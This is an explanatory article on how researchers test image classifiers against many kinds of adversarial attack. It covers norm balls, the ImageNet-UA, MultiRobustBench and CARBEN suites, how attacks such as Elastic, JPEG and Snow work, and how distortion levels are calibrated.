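# Testing adversarial robustness with many kinds of attack at calibrated distortion levels

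## What is being measured, and what does one norm ball leave out?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "black swan" or "espresso maker", to a picture. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Someone can often alter a picture so that the network mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a model robust if it keeps giving the right label under attack. Since the mid-2010s, they have mostly measured robustness by letting an attack change the pixels by a small fixed amount and counting the pictures that the model still labels correctly. From 2019 on, several groups have proposed a broader test that uses many kinds of attack, such as warping, compression noise and simulated snow, each at several strengths calibrated beforehand.

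### Norms, ε and robust accuracy

Interest in small changes goes back to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that slightly changing the pixel values of a picture that a strong classifier labels correctly can change the label. The two pictures typically look the same to a person, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Finding such a change is easiest with white-box access, where the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. The attacker can then calculate the gradient, which describes how the model's error changes when each pixel value rises a little. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, follows the gradient for many small steps and returns the picture to the permitted range after each one.

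A permitted range presupposes a way to measure the size of a change, and researchers use norms for this. Write the change as a list of numbers $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, one for each pixel value. The three common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

L1 is the total of all the changes, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

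Take a grey patch of three by three pixels, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Each row reads 20, 20, 220, so a dark area meets a bright one, and the bright area continues to the right of the patch. Here are three ways to alter it:

| Change to the patch | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 4 levels brighter | 36 | 12 | 4 |
| Only the centre pixel changes, from 20 to 56 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
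| The picture moves one pixel to the left | 600 | 346 | 200 |

Brightening the whole patch and brightening only its centre are equally large changes under L1, but under L∞ the change to the centre is nine times as large. Moving the picture by one pixel changes the middle column from 20 to 220, which is by far the largest change under every norm, yet hardly anyone would notice it in a full photograph. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about one-pixel shifts.

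A norm ball is the set of all changes no larger than a limit, written ε. An L∞ ball with ε = 8 contains the uniform brightening but not the other two changes. This limit usually appears as 8/255 because most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently) even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and report the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can lower it, and a badly tuned one makes the model look more robust than it is.

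The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and trains the model to label the attacked versions correctly. In most papers, the training and test attacks are limited to the same norm ball.

### Why researchers settled on one norm and one ε

RobustBench, a public leaderboard and code library, is the best-known example of the usual test and ranks models separately for L∞ and L2 perturbations. The L∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs. The L2 limit on the two CIFAR datasets is 0.5. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that sets step sizes automatically. The top CIFAR-10 entry in Croce and colleagues' paper correctly classified 92.23% of unaltered pictures and 66.58% after AutoAttack at the L∞ limit.

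Even these two limits allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the L∞ limit, the change has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 just meets the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

Such a test is attractive because it is precise. If ε is small enough, no permitted change alters what the picture shows, so the original label stays valid and nobody has to recheck the attacked pictures. Gilmer and colleagues trace this use of the norm ball to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. The test also takes little effort, because gradients automate the search for a change that causes an error, and a RobustBench user can start the whole evaluation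 with one line of code.

Comparability mattered at least as much, because researchers had a poor record of testing their own defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), a paper mostly about language models, reports that later attacks bypassed over 50 published defences. A leaderboard with one limit and one set of attacks removes much of the room for error. Croce and colleagues also exclude models whose design hampers gradient-based attacks without making them much more robust, such as models that behave randomly or have zero gradients. The live RobustBench page even notes that one entry's method used a limit of about 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

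### Attackers who ignore the norm

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found almost the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a random picture from the dataset and may change it within a norm ball. They then looked for real attackers who work under these rules, and found no convincing case in which the attacker needed a change that people could not detect. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter crops the video or films a television screen, since the viewers do not mind. A spammer composes an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. In each case, the attacker has to preserve some content or avoid suspicion, or faces no restriction on the input.

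The norm is also not a good measure of what people can detect. Some images at a given L2 distance from an original look almost the same as it, while others look plainly different, so raising ε does not help.

To show how much the two goals differ, Gilmer and colleagues attacked what was then the best defended model for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Other researchers had failed to break it within its L∞ limit of 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, by any amount, which left the digit readable. They also drew lines at random angles across the digits, without any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six attempts to produce an error. An even simpler attack is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, and adversarial training can make that easier. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019,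 rewritten in 2023), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, on unaltered ImageNet pictures. It classified 76.1% correctly after normal training and 54.5% after adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

Even if every attacker respected some norm, the defender would still rarely know the attack in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with online advertising, where they say advertisers perturb pixels to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. They cite *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), which supports a somewhat different claim. Tramèr and colleagues observed an arms race over page code, in which Facebook kept rearranging the code behind its "Sponsored" captions so that ad blockers would not find them. The researchers perturbed the pixels themselves, in attacks that succeeded against all seven visual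 ad detectors they targeted.

Tramèr and colleagues also answer Gilmer directly. They call the small-perturbation rules "entirely appropriate" for ad blocking, because the advertiser can inspect the blocker's model, must get one particular ad past it, and does not want the user to notice anything. The example is therefore weak evidence against norms, but better evidence that attackers switch methods when a defence blocks one.

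*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) classifies a defender's knowledge by comparing the attacks available during development with those the model will meet later. The defender has full knowledge if the two sets are identical, and partial knowledge if only some of the later attacks are known. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the realistic case for image classification. An attack in the test that the defender did not train on is an unforeseen attack. OpenAI's blog post *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the first version of the paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, gives fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers as examples. It warns that testing with one type of distortion can give a false sense of security, because robustness to one type often fails to carry over to another.

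### What the narrow test has in its favour

Other people can refute a robustness claim when it is narrow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. An attack within that limit that lowers accuracy below 90% would disprove the claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains which attacks count against a claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes up to 1.5, an L∞ attack of size 0.1 is useful research on the system's limits but does not break the defence. By that standard, the background attack on MNIST did not refute any claim the model's developers had made.

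Limited progress on the narrow problem is a reason for caution about widening it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that robustness within norm balls remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. For language models, where attackers have no meaningful bound, they report that success is harder to define and progress harder to track. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to set the original toy problem and also co-wrote the critique, says in one of the critique's footnotes that work on small changes can be useful basic research.

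Both Rando and colleagues and Croce and colleagues describe robustness within a small norm ball as necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who may crop or repaint a picture may also add invisible noise, so a model that fails the single-norm test fails against this attacker too. The test is therefore worth keeping, but passing it meets only one condition among many, so it is a mistake to read the result as a general measure of security.

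Gilmer and colleagues proposed a practical way to widen the test while keeping its rules precise. Researchers would define several families of changes that preserve a picture's content, withhold one or more families during training, and test on the withheld ones. The suites do essentially this, and give each family of attacks its own explicit limit.

### The broader goal as a formula

Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as

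$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model. $A$ is one adversary, and its perturbation set $S_x^A$ contains all the versions of $x$ that it may produce. For a warping attack, the set contains every picture made by bending $x$ up to a certain limit, and for a snow attack, it contains $x$ under every permitted snowfall. $\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}$ equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 0 if any version in the set fools the model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pictures in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the adversaries in $\mathcal{A}$.

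If $\mathcal{A}$ contains a single adversary whose perturbation set is a norm ball around $x$, the formula gives ordinary robust accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues also require that the model let attackers compute gradients and that the defender not use the adversaries in $\mathcal{A}$ to develop the defence.

The formula takes the worst case within each adversary's set and then averages across adversaries. The average is open to dispute, because a real attacker who discovers that a model is weak against warping will keep using it. Dai and colleagues therefore allow for both an average and a worst case over attacks. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks, and testing defences outside the threat models they were trained for, among Nicholas Carlini's criticisms of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. ImageNet-UA does both by design, since it is meant to measure how well a defence generalises.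 But nobody knows how often each attack will occur in practice. The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA gives eight attacks equal weight, so its score is an average over a list the designers chose.

Unforeseen robustness differs from robustness to common corruptions, such as random noise, blur or weather effects, which have no attacker behind them. RobustBench ranks models on corruptions separately, averaging their accuracy over corruption types and severities. This amounts to replacing the minimum in the formula with an average over random draws. Suppose a model mislabels a photograph under 2 of 100 random snowfalls. It scores 98% on this photograph in a corruption test, but zero against an attack that finds one of the two bad snowfalls. Kaufmann and colleagues built their Pixel, Snow, JPEG and Fog attacks by making existing corruptions differentiable, so that they could be optimised using gradients.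 The attacks in their suite have a moderate effect on accuracy without optimisation, but cause large drops when optimised.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, however, Gilmer et al. (2019) present evidence that mistakes on adversarial examples and mistakes on randomly corrupted pictures are forms of the same phenomenon. They recommend measuring error on noisy pictures as an easy check on defences.

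### The benchmarks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* has changed so much since 2019 that its scores mean little without the version they come from.

- The earlier text, by Daniel Kang and colleagues, runs each attack at six distortion sizes and compares a model's accuracy with that of models trained on the same attack. The resulting ratio is UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness), and mUAR is its mean over six attacks.
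- The 2023 text, by Kaufmann and colleagues, offers nineteen attacks outside the usual norm balls, eighteen of them new. Its ImageNet-UA benchmark uses eight core attacks at three distortion levels, and its score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the plain mean accuracy over the eight, at the medium level unless stated otherwise.
- MultiRobustBench, by Dai and colleagues, tests 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, and reports both average and worst-case scores.
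- CARBEN, which Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *CARBEN*, introduced, applies several changes to the same picture in sequence: an L∞ attack together with shifts of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and a rotation. Dai and colleagues object that such global changes are weaker than attacks that optimise over individual pixels.

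## Which attacks make up a suite, and how does each work?

All nineteen attacks in the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA follow one recipe. Kaufmann and colleagues write the attacked picture as

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A(x,\delta)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $A$ is a fixed procedure for editing it, and $\delta$ is a list of hidden settings that the attacker chooses for that procedure. In the snow attack, $A$ draws snowflakes over the picture and $\delta$ holds the brightness of each flake. Depending on the attack, $p$ is 2 or ∞.

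In an ordinary norm-ball attack, $A$ adds $\delta$ to the pixels, so a limit on $\delta$ also limits how much the pixels can change. In the suite, the norm usually limits only the attack's settings, and the resulting pixel change depends on the procedure and the picture. For example, a white snowflake changes the pixel values of black fur a lot but barely changes those of a white wall. Because ε limits settings, its unit differs between attacks. The medium limit is 0.05 for Wood and 15 for Snow, but the ratio between these numbers doesn't measure the attacks' relative strength.

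PGD starts from random settings $\delta$ and searches for harmful ones as it does for harmful pixel changes, except that each step adjusts $\delta$ and then reapplies $A$ to the original picture. This works only if $A$ is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change to a setting causes a tiny, calculable change in the pixels.

The 2023 text describes the search as minimising the model's loss on the correct label. That would make the picture easier to classify, so the attack must maximise this loss instead. In the earlier text, Kang and colleagues minimised the loss on a wrong label that they wanted the model to choose.

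The attacks are much weaker without gradients. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced gradients with a random search that ran the model 1,000 times per picture, average accuracy under attack was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% when the attacks used gradients.

### Elastic, step by step

Elastic bends a picture as if someone had printed it on rubber. It is the only one of the nineteen that Kaufmann and colleagues do not claim as new, since they adapted it from a 2018 attack by Chaowei Xiao and colleagues. On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet models, it works as follows:

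1. The attack gives every pixel an arrow, made up of a horizontal and a vertical number. This field of arrows, $W$, has 224 × 224 × 2 = 100,352 numbers, and they are the settings $\delta$.
2. A Gaussian filter replaces each arrow with a weighted average of the arrows around it, in which near neighbours count most. Kang and colleagues use a filter 25 pixels wide with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels. The result is a smooth field, $V$.
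3. For each position $(i,j)$ in the new picture, the attack looks up the original picture at $(i,j)+V(i,j)$.
4. This point usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, which is called bilinear interpolation.
5. The gradient passes back through the interpolation and the filter to $W$. PGD adjusts $W$, returns it to the permitted range and repeats the process.

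Suppose the point lies a fraction $a$ of a pixel to the right of one pixel and a fraction $b$ below it. If the four surrounding values are $p_{00}$ (top left), $p_{10}$ (top right), $p_{01}$ (bottom left) and $p_{11}$ (bottom right), the new value is

$$(1-a)(1-b)\,p_{00}+a(1-b)\,p_{10}+(1-a)b\,p_{01}+ab\,p_{11}.$$

In the grey patch from the previous section, each row has the values 20, 20, 220. If the arrow at the centre points a quarter of a pixel to the right, then $a=0.25$ and $b=0$, and the new value is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 220 = 70. The centre is now 50 levels brighter, more than six times what the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 allows, although the content has moved by only a quarter of a pixel. The same arrow in the left column changes nothing, because the pixels on both sides of the new point have the value 20. Elastic therefore makes large changes along edges and leaves flat areas unchanged.

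Without the smoothing step, neighbouring pixels could move in opposite directions and the picture would break up. With a standard deviation of 3 pixels and weights that add up to one, a single arrow contributes less than 2% of its length to the movement of its own pixel. Many neighbouring arrows have to point in similar directions before anything moves noticeably, so the picture bends in broad curves. Kaufmann and colleagues added this step to make the attack suitable for larger pictures.

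The two versions of the paper limit the arrows differently. Kang and colleagues cap every component of every arrow at ε, which is an L∞ limit, while the 2023 settings list an L2 limit. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of all the arrows, so the attack can bend one region strongly if it bends the others very little.

### The other seven core attacks

**JPEG** changes the compressed form of the picture. The JPEG format cuts a picture into small patches and describes each patch as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to save space. In the attack, $\delta$ changes these amounts, each by no more than ε, and $A$ converts the result back into pixels. Changing a single amount adds a faint wave across the whole patch, so the picture looks like an over-compressed photograph. Rounding makes gradients hard to use, because a small change before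 rounding usually makes no difference afterwards. Kaufmann and colleagues deal with this using ideas from a 2017 paper by Richard Shin and Dawn Song.

**Pixel** makes a picture look low in resolution. It divides the picture into square blocks and calculates the average colour of each. The settings control how far each block moves towards its average colour. Because the limit is an L2 budget, the attack can flatten the blocks that most affect the model's output and keep the rest sharp.

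**Glitch** imitates a damaged image file. It greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars, and shifts the red, green and blue channels separately within each bar. Coloured fuzz appears where the channels no longer line up.

**Wood** lays a pattern like tree rings over the picture. The formula for the pattern is $\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances from a centre. Its value rises and falls with distance, which produces concentric rings. The settings alter $u$ and $v$, which makes the rings bend and bunch together.

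**Gabor** covers parts of the picture with small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. The attack starts with a mostly empty grid and places a patch at each filled point. The settings are the values in this grid.

**Snow** also starts from a mostly empty grid, but a filter turns each filled point into a snowflake. The settings are the grid's non-zero values, which control how bright each flake is.

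**Kaleidoscope** scatters randomly coloured polygons over the picture, then adjusts the colour inside each polygon and lightens or darkens individual pixels on its border.

Snow and Gabor differ slightly between the two versions of the paper. In the earlier version, Snow also adjusted the direction of the falling flakes, and Gabor adjusted the stripes themselves, including their orientation. Kang and colleagues noticed that the flakes became fainter as the search went on. Light snow in well-chosen places exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

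The 2023 paper reports accuracy under both random and optimised settings, which shows how much optimisation strengthens each attack. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 that classified 75.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

| Attack | Norm on δ | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L∞ | 74.3% | 0% |
| Elastic | L2 | 62.8% | 22.2% |
| Wood | L∞ | 55.7% | 30.8% |
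| Glitch | L∞ | 55.8% | 10% |
| Kaleidoscope | L∞ | 6.3% | 4.3% |
| Pixel | L2 | 74.1% | 4.8% |
| Snow | L2 | 74.8% | 3.1% |
| Gabor | L∞ | 47.7% | 30.4% |

These attacks were probably gentler than those at the benchmark's medium level, where a ResNet-50 averages only 1.6% accuracy. Random JPEG noise, pixelation and snow are almost harmless to this network, and nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from optimising them. But Kaleidoscope's random polygons reduce accuracy to 6.3% on their own, and optimising them lowers it by only two more points. For this network, Kaleidoscope is closer to a common corruption than to a worst-case attack. That is partly a weakness of the network, because ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a newer design, still classifies 60.7% of images correctly with random polygons and 3.5% after optimisation.

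### The eleven extra attacks

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the core eight because they were varied and worked against both small and large models. They suggest using the other eleven to tune defences and to test new methods more fully. The eleven fall into four groups according to what they do to the picture:

- **Moving parts of the picture.** Klotski cuts the picture into blocks and slides them about. Whirlpool twists the picture around several points, and the settings control the strength of each twist.
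- **Drawing something on top.** Fog adjusts an algorithm that computer-graphics programmers use to render natural-looking fog. Fractional Brownian Motion (FBM) overlays several layers of cloudy noise, some coarse and some fine. Polkadot places coloured circles at random points and adjusts their size.
- **Blending the picture with another version or another picture.** Blur mixes each pixel with a blurred copy. Texture draws the outlines of objects in black and fades the rest towards white, which leaves a silhouette. Mix blends in a picture from a different class.
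- **Restricting ordinary pixel noise or moving it elsewhere.** Edge finds the outlines of objects and attacks only the pixels on them. Prison places grey bars across the picture and changes only the pixels inside the bars. HSV attacks the picture after converting it from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness.

Edge is a standard pixel attack that leaves most pixels unchanged, so every picture it produces also lies in the L∞ ball of the same size. It therefore barely fits Kaufmann and colleagues' description of all nineteen attacks as lying outside the usual norm balls. With Mix, if enough of a second animal shows through the first, it is no longer obvious that the original label is right.

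Fog and L1 were among the six attacks in the earlier mUAR score, but Fog is now an extra and L1 is no longer included. Only Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor count towards the main score in both versions.

### What the designers required, and what they left out

The attacks had to meet several conditions:

- The attack must be differentiable, so that a few dozen gradient steps can replace a long search.
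- Its limit must define exactly which pictures it may produce.
- Changing ε must make it weaker or stronger.
- It must preserve what the picture shows.
- It must work on any image dataset without extra preparation.
- It must not depend on a separate generative model, that is, a network trained to produce pictures.

Kang and colleagues explain which earlier attacks fail these conditions. Researchers had fooled classifiers with patches on stop signs and with spectacle frames, but someone has to make these objects, and each works only on certain kinds of picture. Logan Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted pictures, but found the best rotation by brute force. Yang Song and colleagues produced adversarial pictures with a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, but Kang and colleagues consider the attack weak and limited to simple pictures. Haonan Qiu and colleagues used a generative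 adversarial network (GAN), which can be unstable. In the 2023 text, Kang and colleagues add that it is often hard to set an exact limit on attacks that use generative models. The two generative attacks date from 2018 and 2019, before diffusion models became the standard way to generate images, so the complaints about weakness and instability may no longer hold, but the difficulty of setting a limit is more basic.

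These conditions make the suite quick to run and its results easy to repeat, but they favour attacks that suit a benchmark over attacks that people are likely to carry out. For example, the suite does not include the fake eyeglasses and adversarial stickers from OpenAI's announcement. The Prison attack comes closest, since it was inspired by patch attacks. Someone concerned mainly with tampering with physical objects would learn little from the eight core attacks.

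Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still label the pictures. Four raters saw each picture and either chose from a list of labels or marked it as too corrupted. The majority chose the right label for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and for between 90.0% and 93.4% of pictures from seven of the core attacks. For Glitch, the majority was right only 80.2% of the time, and raters marked 16% of the pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors on Glitch may therefore be on pictures that people can't recognize either.

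Raters knew from the instructions that one of the listed labels was correct, so they could sometimes find it by elimination, whereas an ImageNet model has to choose among 1,000 labels. The study is good evidence that most attacked pictures remain recognisable, but it does not show that people would reach 90% on the model's task. It also covers only the eight core attacks, so the doubt about Mix remains.

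### The nine attack types in MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench has a different balance. It uses CIFAR-10, with its tiny pictures, and includes the ordinary norm balls that ImageNet-UA keeps out of its score. Dai and colleagues rank models on these nine attack types:

| Attack type | What the attack changes |
|---|---|
| L1, L2 and L∞ (three types) | Pixel values, within the norm ball |
| StAdv | The position of each pixel |
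| Elastic | The position of each pixel, after smoothing |
| ReColor | Colours, through a function that replaces one colour with another |
| L1 JPEG and L∞ JPEG (two types) | The wave patterns in the compressed picture |
| LPIPS | Pixel values, within a limit on perceptual distance |

For the three norm balls, Dai and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks, because running all four at twenty strengths would take too long.

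StAdv is the attack by Xiao and colleagues from which Elastic descends. Both move pixels along a field of arrows, but they keep the field smooth in different ways. Elastic passes it through a filter, so a rough field cannot occur. StAdv adds a penalty for roughness and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(x,f)+\tau\,\ell_{\text{flow}}(f),$$

where $f$ is the field of arrows. The first term falls as the model comes closer to an error, the second rises when neighbouring arrows disagree, and $\tau$ sets the balance between them. Dai and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.0025/ε, so a stronger attack also has more freedom to distort the picture unevenly. ReColor uses the same kind of objective for colours and penalises neighbouring pixels whose colours change in different ways.

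Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to avoid penalties of this kind. With a penalty, the roughness of the final picture depends on the compromise the search reaches. In Elastic, the filter and ε determine which pictures are possible before the search begins, which makes it easier to say what a model has withstood.

LPIPS attacks limit changes to a picture using a distance meant to match human judgement better than a norm on pixels. This distance compares a trained network's internal responses to the original and altered pictures. Dai and colleagues use AlexNet, an early image classifier, so the limit depends on what AlexNet responds to. They run two attacks and count a picture as correctly classified only if the model withstands both. Perceptual PGD, much like ordinary PGD, takes a step and then returns the picture to the permitted distance. The Lagrange perceptual attack instead adds a penalty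 to its objective when the picture moves too far.

Several of the nine attack types are alike. Three are norm balls, two are warps and two are JPEG attacks, so a defence that happens to suit warps does well on two of the nine. None of the nine hides part of the picture. The website also shows results for snow, fog and Gabor noise, but these do not affect the ranking, because Dai and colleagues regard only Elastic and the two JPEG attacks from the earlier ImageNet-UA as designed for CIFAR-10. ImageNet-UA has different gaps. Four of its core eight attacks draw something over the picture, only Elastic bends it, and only Glitch rearranges colours. The two suites share only Elastic and L∞ JPEG, so a model's rank in one may be a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

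### Several changes to one picture

Both benchmarks apply one attack at a time, but a real attacker could tint a picture, rotate it and then add noise. CARBEN tests such combinations. Its method comes from Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, and feeds the result of each change into the next:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=A_{\pi(n)}\big(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))\big),$$

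where $\pi$ is the order of the $n$ changes. One of the six changes is an ordinary L∞ attack. The other five alter the whole picture at once, and a single number controls each: an angle added to the hue, a factor that multiplies the saturation or the contrast, an amount added to the brightness, or an angle of rotation. PGD adjusts these numbers in the same way as it adjusts $\delta$ in ImageNet-UA.

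The order matters because adding and then multiplying gives a different result from multiplying and then adding. If the attack adds 0.2 to the brightness of a pixel with a value of 0.5 and then multiplies by 0.7 to reduce the contrast, the result is 0.49. In the opposite order, the pixel goes to 0.35 and then to 0.55. The gap can be wider for very bright or very dark pixels, because values cannot go above 1 or below 0.

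Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try for every picture. Hsiung and colleagues therefore give each change a weight for each place in the sequence. They blend the possible results according to these weights and use the gradient to shift weight towards the orders that cause the most error. After each update, they rescale the table of weights so that each row and column adds up to one. A standard assignment algorithm then turns the table into a single order. Choosing the order this way raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet compared with random orders.

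Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's global changes are weak, and they find StAdv and ReColor much stronger and harder to notice. This is partly because a rotation has only one setting, while StAdv has two for every pixel, or 2,048 on a CIFAR-10 image. They also point out that CARBEN tests only one strength of each change. MultiRobustBench displays the global colour changes and two kinds of global warp, with six and eight settings, but leaves them all out of its ranking. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research is an author of both benchmarks, so the dispute is partly within one group of researchers.

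The objection that these changes are weak holds for single changes but not for combinations. One CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard published by Hsiung and colleagues classifies 88.74% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.10% after AutoAttack. Combining the five global changes, without any pixel noise, reduces its accuracy to 17.37%, and adding the L∞ attack reduces it to 4.88%.

Some of this strength comes from generous limits. In the supplement to the published version of *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023) allow rotations of up to 10 degrees and changes of up to 30% in saturation and contrast, which seem modest. But they let hue vary over the full colour circle, so the attack can turn a red car green or a brown horse blue. People would still recognise both, but recognising an object in the wrong colour is a very different task from ignoring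 noise that nobody can see.

CARBEN also ranks models differently from AutoAttack, the usual test. For the top ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under L∞ attacks, Hsiung and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.38 between AutoAttack and the full combination, and 0.16 between AutoAttack and the five global changes (1 would mean identical rankings). Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and these ten were similar in robustness, which tends to lower it.

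The top model on CARBEN's leaderboard classifies 70.33% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the five global changes and 21.70% under the full combination, far ahead of the others. But Hsiung and colleagues trained it on these same combinations, so its lead shows that training against known combinations works and doesn't show whether it helps against unforeseen ones. Under AutoAttack, the model classifies 41.92% correctly, about 24 points less than the model that fell to 4.88%.

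## How are low, medium and high distortion set?

CARBEN's hue limit lets an attack turn a red car green, which shows how much a result depends on the range of changes the designers allow. Designers must set this range separately for each attack in a suite because ε has a different unit in each one.

A badly chosen range can also make a model look robust when it isn't. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model trained against L2 attacks seems to resist Elastic as well at small distortion sizes, but larger sizes show that it doesn't. They found a similar problem with L∞-trained models tested against L2 attacks, where one narrow range of sizes suggests that the training helps and another suggests the opposite.

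For example, suppose model A classifies 80%, 70%, 20% and 5% of pictures correctly at four increasing sizes of an attack, and model B classifies 72%, 65%, 50% and 30%. A researcher who tests only the two smallest sizes will rank A first, with an average of 75% against 68.5%. Over all four sizes, B ranks first, with an average of 54% against 44%.

### Matching attacks by how hard they are to train against

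Kang and colleagues compare attacks by asking how well a model can do against an attack that it has trained on. Their main dataset is ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and their reference network is a ResNet-50. They calibrate an attack as follows:

1. They look for a smallest size, ε_min, that is almost harmless. A model trained against the attack at this size should classify attacked pictures about as well as an ordinary model classifies unaltered ones.
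2. They double ε until the accuracy of a model trained on the attack falls below 25%, or until people can't recognise the pictures. The last size is ε_max.
3. They train a model at each size, and attack each of these models at each size.
4. For each attack size, they record the highest accuracy that any of the models reaches. This is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
5. They keep the six sizes whose ATA values lie closest to those of the L∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (on the pixel scale from 0 to 255).

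If $M_{A,\varepsilon'}$ is the model trained against attack $A$ with a maximum size of $\varepsilon'$, step 4 calculates

$$\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)=\max_{\varepsilon'}\ \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon,M_{A,\varepsilon'}),$$

and step 5 chooses the sizes $\varepsilon_1<\dots<\varepsilon_6$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\big|\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)-\mathrm{ATA}(L_\infty,2^{k-1})\big|.$$

The maximum in the first formula matters because the model trained at exactly the tested size is usually not the best one. During training, the attack size varies randomly between zero and a set limit, so a model trained with a limit of 8 mostly sees weaker attacks. The most accurate model at size 8 is usually one trained with a higher limit.

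Gabor shows why the last step is useful. Repeatedly doubling ε from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten candidate sizes, and there are 210 ways to choose six of them. The calibration keeps 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. It skips 50, 100 and 200 because ATA falls only from 79.8% to 66.2% as ε grows sixteenfold from 25 to 400. The L∞ attack causes a similar drop when ε doubles from 4 to 8. If Kang and colleagues had used the six smallest candidates, ATA would presumably have stayed above 66%, and Gabor would have looked weak.

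The table below gives ATA for the L∞ attack and seven others on ImageNet-100. The last column is the sum, in percentage points, of the six gaps between an attack's ATA values and those of L∞.

| Attack | Range of ε | ATA at the six sizes (%) | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 to 32 | 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1, 12.9 | 0 |
| Gabor | 6.25 to 1,600 | 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7, 14.6 | 13.5 |
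| JPEG | 0.0625 to 2 | 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8, 1.1 | 27.6 |
| L2 | 150 to 4,800 | 85.0, 83.5, 79.6, 72.6, 59.1, 19.9 | 36.9 |
| Elastic | 0.25 to 16 | 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0, 22.5 | 39.5 |
| L1 | 9,562.5 to 612,000 | 84.4, 82.7, 76.3, 68.9, 56.4, 36.1 | 42.4 |
| Snow | 0.0625 to 8 | 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5, 41.2 | 52.1 |
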